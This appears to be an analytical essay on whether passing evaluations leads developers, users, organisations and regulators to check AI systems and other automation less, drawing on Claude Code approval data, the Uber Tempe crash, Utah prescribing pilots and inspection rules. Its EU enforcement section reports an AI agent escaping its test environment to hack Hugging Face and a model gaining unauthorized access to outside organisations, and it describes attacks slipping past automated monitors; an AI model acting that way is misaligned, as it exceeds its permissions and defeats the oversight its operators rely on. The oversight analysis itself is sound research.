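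In its April risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that its monitoring had improved since Opus 4.6, but it also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors created significant risks at the time, but warned that the same standard of work wouldn't be good enough for more capable models.

Anthropic extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier models as agents after incidents in outside testing environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. rud.is points out that when Anthropic wrote its August risk report, the monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, and that the company couldn't confirm part of its account of one incident because it had no monitoring record.

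OpenAI also keeps checking for misuse after release. The Future of Life Institute credits it with regularly reporting how it has disrupted malicious uses of its systems.

Most of this additional scrutiny followed an incident, an outside tip or a worrying test result. It shows that developers respond to bad news, but a developer could do that and still neglect models that gave it no cause for concern. Anthropic's regular risk reports are better evidence against complacency, because the company publishes them whether or not anything has gone wrong. In February 2026, for example, it reassessed Sonnet 4, nine months after the model passed.

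### Rushed tests and staff criticism

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the company's safety policy, accuses OpenAI of rushing past evaluations to avoid delaying releases, but gives no figures for how long the tests took. It suggests that if OpenAI won't delay a release, the company should leave a larger safety margin instead of trying to fit in every evaluation beforehand. This would work only if OpenAI finished the remaining evaluations after release, when it would have less reason to hurry.

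Some developers have released models with little or no published evidence of safety. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found no safety evaluation in the document DeepSeek published with its V3 model. It also found that leading companies rarely reported results both with and without a model's safeguards. If a company reports only that a model refused dangerous requests, readers can't tell how much harm the model could do after a jailbreak.

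These criticisms concern how much a pass is worth, so they are only indirectly relevant to how closely developers check a model afterwards. A rushed test makes later checking more valuable. If the developer hasn't published its original results, outsiders have nothing to compare with the model's later behaviour. A company that rushes to release one model may also rush to start the next, but neither source examined whether this reduced later monitoring.

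David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October 2026 and called its culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism carries weight, especially on how OpenAI prepares its reports, because someone in his job may know things that published documents leave out. But a culture can be broken in many ways, and neither his complaint nor OpenAI's reply establishes whether the company relaxes its checks after a model passes.

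### Competition, scarce staff and newer models

If competition were the main reason for reduced checking, companies would probably check less regardless of their test results. Competition does affect their safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some had made pausing conditional on what competitors do. But these promises didn't cover monitoring of released models, so the changes don't show that competition reduces that monitoring.

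A staff shortage fits some of Anthropic's conduct better. Anthropic admitted that it took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that its bug bounty and outside red-teamers found. It also stopped emphasising the review of past conversations because other work seemed more useful. Both suggest that skilled people's time was limited, although Anthropic didn't give this as the reason for the slow fixes.

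Developers also turn their attention to newer models. Before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic's bug bounty tested the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, and after the release it moved to Opus 4, the model the classifiers had to protect. Anthropic's February risk report likewise concentrated on Opus 4.6, the company's newest and most capable model. The pace of releases makes it hard to keep up. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi remarked that the month between the August report's cut-off date and its publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

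For this reason, Anthropic may have done less of the further evaluation it promised for Opus 4. In May 2025, it said it would continue to investigate whether the model needed the stricter protections. Nine months later, it still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 posed. By then it was applying the stricter protections to every model of similar or greater ability, so it had less need for an answer.

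These explanations can all be true, and a pass can still affect how closely a model is checked later. A company with too few people to check everything has to decide which models to check less. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 suggests that test results influence that decision. A company with more staff might have monitored both models equally closely, even with the same results.

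## Do the people and organisations using a model check it less over time?

Developers may decide how closely to monitor a model partly from its test results, but the people who use it are more likely to go by their own experience. In experiments, people check an automated system less carefully after it has worked well for a while. Experienced users of AI coding tools also let those tools do more without approval. There is less evidence about organisations. The best-known figure on AI in healthcare describes a single point in time, so it can't show whether checking declines.

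### Experiments on watching automation

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less well when it has seemed reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. Participants in a flight simulator did some tasks by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. Participants whose system had constant reliability noticed fewer of its failures than those whose system's reliability kept changing.

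The researchers also tested participants whose only task was to monitor the system. These participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Steady reliability therefore seems to impair monitoring most when people have other work to attend to, as most users of AI models do. A nurse who checks AI-drafted letters between patients would probably miss more errors than someone whose only job is to check them.

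Checking a reliable system less often can be sensible, because attention is limited and other tasks need it too. But people who check less often also see fewer of the failures that would persuade them to check more.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice can't overcome it. The review also found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, in which people follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the system didn't point it out. This bias affects teams as well as individuals. An organisation that tells its staff to be careful, or adds a second reviewer, may therefore gain less than it expects.

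These experiments are a limited guide to how people check AI models. A malfunction in a flight simulator has a definite right answer, while a language model's mistake may be one plausible sentence in a long document. Laboratory participants also have little to lose if they miss something. Someone whose own files are at risk might watch more closely, or might watch less because they are busy with other work.

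### A test with an AI coding agent

A more recent study tested people supervising a current AI system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer, and it traditionally asked the user to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

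Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action instead of the user. It blocked 937 of them (89%). The published figures are detailed enough to work out how often the two checks agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
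|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both checks had applied to every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it wrongly allowed. The 5% figure rests on just six cases, but it suggests that a human reviewer may not catch what a machine misses.

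The decline during sessions looks like automation complacency, but testers may instead have become tired or bored, or wanted to finish. Anthropic also doesn't say in its account whether the researchers timed the dangerous command at random. If they didn't, the people who had already answered 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. A better test of complacency would be to give some testers an occasional dangerous command early on and check whether they stayed more alert than testers who had seen only safe ones.

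The exact percentages are also uncertain because the testers weren't working on their own projects and knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for. Anthropic ran the study and used it to support a change to its product, but the finding that human approval is weak also reflects badly on the safeguard Anthropic had relied on until then.

Figures from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment. Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most of the commands are probably safe, so approving them could be right nearly every time, but Anthropic thinks that many people approve by reflex. When Claude Code shows users a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections must be about preferences rather than safety, but they suggest that people still pay attention when they have a real decision to make.

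Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue". This term fits the evidence better than "complacency" in one respect, because repetition alone might cause fatigue. A user who had answered hundreds of requests might stop reading them even if the program had a poor record.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in detail what the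 operator, the system and the company did.

The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed. When it determined that a crash was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid sudden braking after false alarms and to give the operator time to take control.

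The operator was looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Records showed that her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the automated system driving. On the final trip she spent nearly a third of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB called this kind of prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

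That explanation is plausible, but streaming a show at work is also a deliberate breach of the rules, and some people would do it on their first day. One crash isn't enough to show that her attention declined over those 73 trips.

Uber's own checks weakened in the months before the crash. When the operator began training, Uber required two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes about the system. In September and October 2017, it gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made the notes easier to take and that using one operator per car let it run more cars. It didn't cite a good safety record as a reason. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

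Uber could have checked on its operators with the cameras it had installed inside the cars, but it said that its spot-checks of the video were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. No colleague had reported her, Uber had never disciplined her, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

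Her clean record therefore probably did reduce the scrutiny she received, because under its usual practice Uber was unlikely to review video of an operator nobody had reported. The move to one operator made this worse, because a colleague in the next seat would have been the person most likely to report her for using a phone.

Finding violations didn't lead Uber to make regular checks either. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found that 18 operators had broken its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, but it didn't start reviewing everyone's video. If Uber's monitoring had been lax only because of a clean record, these violations would have made it more vigilant. Uber also had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, so its weak oversight had causes other than complacency.

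The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed the company's failings as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website that analysed the report, objects that this blames the operator even though the NTSB's findings emphasise the company's part. A better operator would have solved Uber's problem if the fault was this operator's alone, but if people generally monitor reliable automation badly, any replacement would probably have lost concentration too.

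When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it addressed the wider problem by putting a second person back in each car and limiting time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also added a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.

### How experienced users supervise agents

Users of coding agents also move from constant supervision towards stepping in when they see a need. Anthropic measured this shift in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By the time users reached about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, Blockchain News reports. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

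In the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping also rose over three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that greater ability wasn't the only reason. If users had been responding mainly to better models or better test results, the time would probably have jumped with each release.

On a benign reading, experienced users still check the model, but they have learned that approving every step wastes time, so they watch the overall direction and step in when something looks wrong. The higher rate of interruptions supports this. So does the experiment with paid testers, because the check caught 5% of dangerous commands late in a session, and users who give it up at that point lose little protection.

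Users may instead be watching less. Someone who approves each action doesn't need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. Once they stop approving each action, interrupting is the main way left to correct the agent, so interruptions would probably rise somewhat even if users were paying less attention. Users may also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as remembering a requirement they forgot to mention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) describes experienced users as granting more freedom without intervening much more often.

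Growing trust may not explain all of the shift. Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action by hand. According to the study's text, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the product. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before 750 sessions, which would leave a more trusting group.

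The benign reading also assumes that the user can notice trouble in time. The operator in Tempe was supposed to step in when needed but couldn't because she wasn't looking. A programmer who starts an agent and goes to lunch is in a similar position, although they can often undo the result. Interruption rates can't show whether users notice trouble in time, because they don't count the harmful actions that users failed to interrupt.

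Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the agent's command-line version had created a standing rule letting some commands run without asking for permission. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to permit almost any command. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission requests. These figures are direct evidence that users as a whole checked the agent less over time, but they don't show that good experience with the agent caused the change.

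In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. Most actions now go ahead without a human decision, but the automated check blocked far more dangerous commands in the experiment than human reviewers did, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. Counting only human approvals would miss this check and make scrutiny appear to have collapsed.

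Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different kinds of work.

Auto mode increases checking after bad results. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By then the user may have paid little attention for an hour and may know little about what the agent has been doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

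Someone has to notice when the automated check starts missing attacks, and months without a known failure could make that person less careful too. During a two-week trial, Apollo Research tested the check with deliberately difficult attacks. The check missed 12% of them at first, and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic would learn more about the check from continued attacks of this kind than from a lack of user complaints.

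### What organisations do after they adopt a model

Companies that use coding agents have reasons to reduce human approval that have little to do with an agent's clean record. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome permission requests were leading its engineers to bypass checks entirely. Garner Health made auto mode the default for its 550 employees. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished changes in the morning. Those reviewers can see the whole result but can't prevent harm the agent has already done. These are a supplier's accounts of satisfied customers, so they are weak evidence of how most companies behave.

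In healthcare, the 9% figure that Dolin and colleagues took from an earlier review is about whether FDA-registered AI tools come with a surveillance plan, so it doesn't measure how much hospitals check them.

The finding that 9% of tools have a plan also doesn't show a decline, because the other 91% may never have had one. To find out whether checking declines, researchers would have to follow the same hospitals from the day they adopted a tool, recording how many cases staff reviewed each month and what they found. They would also need to separate hospitals where the tool had performed well from those where it had caused trouble.

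Dolin and colleagues describe current monitoring of predictive tools, such as software that estimates a patient's risk, as manual, sporadic and reactive. This is partly because checking a prediction requires finding out what happened to the patient, which can be slow, expensive or impossible. A hospital may therefore check very little even if its staff don't trust the tool.

Average results can also give a hospital false confidence. Suppose a tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% for a group that makes up 5% of patients. Its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, which staff could easily dismiss as chance.

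Waiting for complaints is especially risky with general-purpose models. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework written mostly by Google staff, that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own. They point out that people change how they phrase requests, and what they expect, as they gain experience with a model. A doctor who has had good results with simple questions may start asking harder ones. The doctor's growing trust would then make the earlier results less relevant and the doctor less likely to check new answers.

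The framework divides the work after release between developers, who watch for changes in the system's performance, and the organisations using it, which check whether it is safe in their own setting. This makes sense because each can see things the other can't, but it also risks a hospital treating the developer's monitoring as a substitute for its own.

### Utah's plan for checking AI prescriptions less

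Utah planned from the start to reduce physicians' checks on an AI system that prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The company Nolla Health runs the one-year pilot. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. In the third, a physician reviews a sample each week.

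The rule of three gives the highest error rate consistent with a perfect record at each stage. The table counts the first 100 patients as part of the 500. If the second stage instead adds another 500, the final bound falls from 0.6% to 0.5%. The last column assumes that the reviewing physician notices only half the errors.

| Stage | Physician's role | Patients reviewed by the end | Upper bound if no errors occur | Upper bound if physicians notice half |
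|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approves each prescription in advance | 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 2 | Reviews prescriptions daily after the system issues them | 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 3 | Reviews a weekly sample | Depends on the sample | Depends on the sample | Depends on the sample |

Even with a perfect first stage, the system could therefore still write up to three bad prescriptions per 100 patients when it starts prescribing by itself. Rare errors could easily go undetected in both early stages. A system that made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of getting through 500 patients without making one.

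This may be acceptable for acne creams. The system chooses only from treatments approved in advance, doesn't prescribe oral medicines and doesn't treat severe acne. Most mistakes should be mild, and a physician who spots one the next day can still contact the patient. The same numbers would be much harder to defend for a drug that could kill someone with the first dose.

The assumption about what physicians notice matters because they are monitoring a system that usually seems right. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. A reviewer who has just approved 60 sensible prescriptions may not examine the next one closely. Agreement is stronger evidence if physicians choose a treatment before they see the system's recommendation, because then they can't simply go along with it.

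At an agreement rate of 96%, about four disagreements would be expected in a run of 100 patients, and the chance of none is below 2%. The pilot therefore needs a rule for deciding which disagreements count as errors. Otherwise, people who want the pilot to advance could treat each one as a difference of opinion.

The weekly sample sets a minimum level of checking that a clean record cannot reduce, at least while the pilot lasts. Its value depends on its size, because a small sample can reveal a serious deterioration fairly quickly but is poor at revealing a slight one. Suppose the physician reviews 20 prescriptions a week. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, there is about a 36% chance that the first week's sample contains no errors, and a 13% chance that the first two weeks' samples contain none. If the error rate rises only to 1%, there is a 45% chance that four weeks of samples contain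 none.

### Whether errors bring the checks back

Utah's rules allow checking to increase again. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Department of Commerce asks companies that apply for such pilots to set benchmarks for moving to the next phase and to explain how they will return to an earlier one if results get worse. Nolla must follow the safety protocol in its contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which also makes the company fully responsible for monitoring. Published descriptions of the pilot's three stages give numbers of patients but no error rate that would automatically send the pilot back a stage.

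An automatic rule would be more dependable than a general power to intervene, because officials who have praised a pilot may hesitate to reverse it after one mistake, and the company has a financial interest in going forward. For example, a rule could return the system to full review after two serious errors in any 100 sampled prescriptions, without anyone having to argue for the review at the time.

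An earlier pilot in Utah offers some evidence that the state doesn't automatically move companies to the next phase. In that pilot, which also has three phases, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal before it went to a pharmacy and that Doctronic had to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the second phase. The state receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks.

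In early data from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with Doctronic as often as they agreed with each other, and most disagreements involved mild risks. These results could have justified less checking, but the state still removed one drug from the list and started an independent evaluation. The pilot was under pressure from the medical board at the time.

Accounts differ on how many prescription renewals physicians review in Doctronic's first phase. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in *each class of drug*, followed by random sampling of about 10%. The system covers 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's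 AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so 250 renewals in total would average little more than one per drug. A good record with common blood pressure pills could then reduce checking of a psychiatric drug that the system had hardly ever renewed. If physicians reviewed 250 renewals in every class and found no errors, the state could be 95% confident that the error rate in each class was below 1.2%.

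## Do regulators and courts go easier on those with clean records?

Regulators often inspect a company less when its record is good, and some follow written rules for doing so. Factory inspectors have for decades used a fuller version of Utah's staged plan, with fixed conditions for both reducing and increasing checks. US courts also hear fewer kinds of claim about a medical device that has passed the FDA's fullest review. The EU, by contrast, offers lighter supervision to AI companies that sign its Code of Practice, regardless of their models' test results.

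### How factory inspectors step down and back up

A buyer who receives goods in large batches, or lots, usually tests a sample from each lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sets three levels of inspection and the conditions for moving between them. The current international standard, ISO 2859-1, descends from that document, according to *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026).

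| Move | Conditions in the 1989 standard |
|---|---|
| Normal to reduced | Inspectors accepted the last 10 lots, the samples contained few enough defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection seems desirable |
| Reduced to normal | Inspectors reject one lot or get a borderline result, production becomes irregular, or other conditions warrant it |
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
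| Tightened to normal | Inspectors accept five lots in a row |
| Tightened to a complete stop | Inspectors have rejected five lots under tightened inspection |

After a stop, acceptance can't resume until someone has corrected the problem, and it resumes at the tightened level.

Suppose 1% of the valves a factory makes are defective. Under normal inspection, the buyer tests 80 valves from each lot and rejects the lot if three or more are defective. After ten good lots, the buyer moves to reduced inspection and tests only 32. The buyer still rejects the lot if three or more are defective. If two are defective, the buyer accepts the lot but returns to normal inspection for the next one.

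Then a machine wears out and the defect rate rises to 5%. A lot of this quality would pass normal inspection 23% of the time, but it passes reduced inspection 79% of the time, so the factory's clean record has made it much easier for bad valves to get through. This doesn't last long, because each bad lot has a 48% chance of ending reduced inspection, which rises to 86% over three lots in a row. Back on normal inspection, the buyer rejects about three-quarters of the lots and soon moves to the tightened level, where two defects in 80 are enough for rejection and only 9% of lots pass.

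The factory needs ten good lots to earn reduced inspection and can lose it after one bad lot. The buyer also has to tighten inspection when the conditions are met, but can choose whether to reduce it. The current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), keeps this difference, describing the move to tightened inspection as automatic protection for the consumer and reduced inspection as an incentive that the responsible authority may offer. It also lets inspectors skip randomly chosen lots if the producer and product have qualified.

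Three restrictions in these rules would matter if they were applied to AI. Inspectors apply the 1989 rules separately to each class of defect, so good results on one class don't reduce checks on another. The ISO standard covers a series of lots from one producer using one production process, so Heron 2, which came from a new training run, would have to start again at normal inspection. The 1989 standard also warns that its plans don't suit products whose defect rates are measured in parts per million, and the worst failures of an AI model may be rarer than that.

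### How fewer inspections can produce more compliance

A machine doesn't wear out more slowly because an inspector is coming, but a company may behave better to avoid inspections. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington published a model of how a regulator with a small budget and low fines could take advantage of this. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, describe the model and tested it with these numbers:

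| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection in each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if inspectors find a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Average fine per period for a firm that always violates | 10 | 150 |
| What an inspection can change | A violator moves to the strict group | A compliant firm has a 90% chance of moving to the lenient group |

Suppose complying costs a firm 200 per period. The average fine is lower than that in either group, so a firm that thought only about the current period would never comply. But each period has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so the firm also has to consider which group it will be in later.

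For a firm that starts in the strict group, violating in every period has a total expected cost of 1,500, and complying in every period costs 2,000. The cheapest plan, at about 877, is to comply until an inspection moves the firm into the lenient group, and to violate whenever it is there.

If 1,000 firms follow that plan, in the long run about 308 will be in the strict group at any time, and all of those will comply. The regulator makes about 292 inspections per period. If it spread those inspections evenly and fined every violator it caught 300, violators would pay an average of 88 per period and no firm would comply. By inspecting known violators more often, the regulator gets about 308 firms to comply with the same number of inspections.

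The other 692 firms have the cleaner records, but they are all violating. They are in the lenient group because nobody has caught them recently. Firms with compliance costs below 10 would comply in both groups, and firms with costs above about 350 would comply in neither. A regulator that can't tell these firms apart learns little about a firm's safety from knowing it is in the lenient group, even though the scheme has increased overall compliance.

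People respond to these incentives less sharply than the model predicts. When 114 students played the part of firms, those in the version with the numbers above complied 11% of the time in the lenient group and 63% in the strict one, compared with predicted rates of 0% and 100%. The students stood to earn only about $7 to $15, so a company with millions at stake might calculate more carefully.

Evidence from real firms is limited, partly because nobody knows what uninspected firms are doing. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills in which firms caught violating the rules were inspected more often for one or two quarters. In a Canadian study of petroleum storage sites, inspections only slightly deterred later violations. Harrington's model may also not explain why firms comply when fines are low. *Regulatory dealing* suggests that a regulator may instead tolerate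 some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

### What Harrington's model needs

The model works only if inspectors can recognise violations. If they miss half of them and record those firms as compliant, a firm in the strict group can violate the rules and still return to the lenient group. The expected cost of always violating then falls from 1,500 to about 389, while complying only in the strict group costs about 673, so the firm would stop complying altogether.

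Firms also need to believe that a violation will bring stricter treatment and that good behaviour can end it. If a compliant firm had only a 10% chance of returning to the lenient group after an inspection, complying in the strict group would cost about 1,737, and the firm would rather violate and pay the fines. A regulator that never relaxed its inspections would therefore remove part of the firm's incentive to comply.

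Finally, a firm that expects to close or leave the market soon has little reason to build up a good record. If the chance of another period were 40% instead of 90%, always violating would cost 250, less than the roughly 267 it would cost to comply in the strict group.

The regulator also needs to know roughly how much compliance costs firms. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington assumed identical firms with known compliance costs, and finds that Harrington's results don't necessarily hold without those assumptions.

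### Safe workplaces and nuclear plants

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has something like Harrington's lenient group for workplaces with good safety systems. To join its Voluntary Protection Programs, a site normally needs injury rates below its industry's average and must pass an on-site review. OSHA then exempts it from routine scheduled inspections, although it still investigates complaints, deaths and serious accidents.

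A site needs low injury rates to join, so low rates at these sites don't show that the programmes work. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OSHA had no goals or measures for judging the programmes' performance. OSHA had commissioned a study of the programmes' effectiveness, but design flaws and low response rates made it unreliable.

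After a death at a participating site, OSHA's staff were supposed to review whether the site still belonged in the programme. The GAO found no record of such reviews in the files it examined, and some sites stayed in the programme even though they no longer met its standards. This weakens the threat of returning to normal inspection, which Harrington's model depends on. The site visit before admission is a strength, since a site can't join simply because nobody has caught it breaking the rules.

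Under the oversight process it introduced in 2000, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives every operating reactor a baseline programme of inspections, which a clean record cannot reduce. Plants with worse results receive more inspections. The NRC also stations inspectors at the plants.

The floor didn't prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressurised cooling water. The previous year, the NRC had asked plants where the tubes passing through the lid were at risk of cracking to inspect those tubes by the end of December, but it allowed Davis-Besse to keep running until mid-February.

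In a 2004 report on the incident, the GAO concluded that the NRC had made fewer inspections and asked fewer questions because it considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer. This is unusually direct evidence that a good reputation reduced scrutiny and helped a danger go unnoticed. The GAO found other causes too. Inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion but hadn't recognised their importance, and the NRC hadn't regarded this kind of corrosion as an immediate concern. More visits might not have helped if inspectors had gone on misreading what they saw. Even with the baseline guaranteeing that inspectors would be at the plant, they might not be suspicious of a company they thought well of.

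### What signing the EU Code changes

Under EU law, a company can sometimes earn a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators assume it complies with the law unless there is evidence that it doesn't. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code offers this presumption, giving companies a strong incentive to sign.

The AI Act itself is less generous. Following a code of practice doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains. Article 55(2), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, lets companies rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard). Only compliance with such a standard creates the presumption, and only for the duties the standard covers.

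Signing the Code still has practical benefits. In its *General FAQ* (2025), the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and says they benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about their measures. Companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A company that opts out of one chapter loses the benefit for that chapter.

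This is a sensible way to use a small staff if signatories reveal more. But a company gets the benefit by signing, before it has any record of following the Code. In Harrington's terms, it starts in the lenient group. The factory rules are more cautious, since every producer starts at normal inspection and has to earn reduced inspection.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risks received additional questions. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 companies received requests. It also reports that questions about copyright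 and transparency went especially to companies that hadn't taken part in voluntary talks or published summaries of their training data. If so, cooperative companies faced fewer questions on those subjects.

The AI Office still questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents involving their models, even though both companies had signed the Code. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but it judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

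In September, a Commission spokesperson said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, as well as about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

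Scrutiny of these two companies therefore rose after bad news, as it should under a switching rule. But the incidents were already making headlines, so they are a weak test of whether the AI Office would notice a problem at a signatory that had stayed out of the news. The Office's questions to all providers of the most advanced models are more encouraging, because a company could receive them without having had an incident. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

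The companies may also have a legal defence. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers testing, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office would have less power over failures during testing than over those after release.

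### When approval limits lawsuits

Lawsuits can uncover problems that regulators have missed, because plaintiffs can often force a company to hand over internal documents. In the United States, whether an injured patient can sue the maker of a medical device depends partly on how the device reached the market. Federal law prevents states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the Supreme Court has had to decide when a lawsuit under state law amounts to such a requirement.

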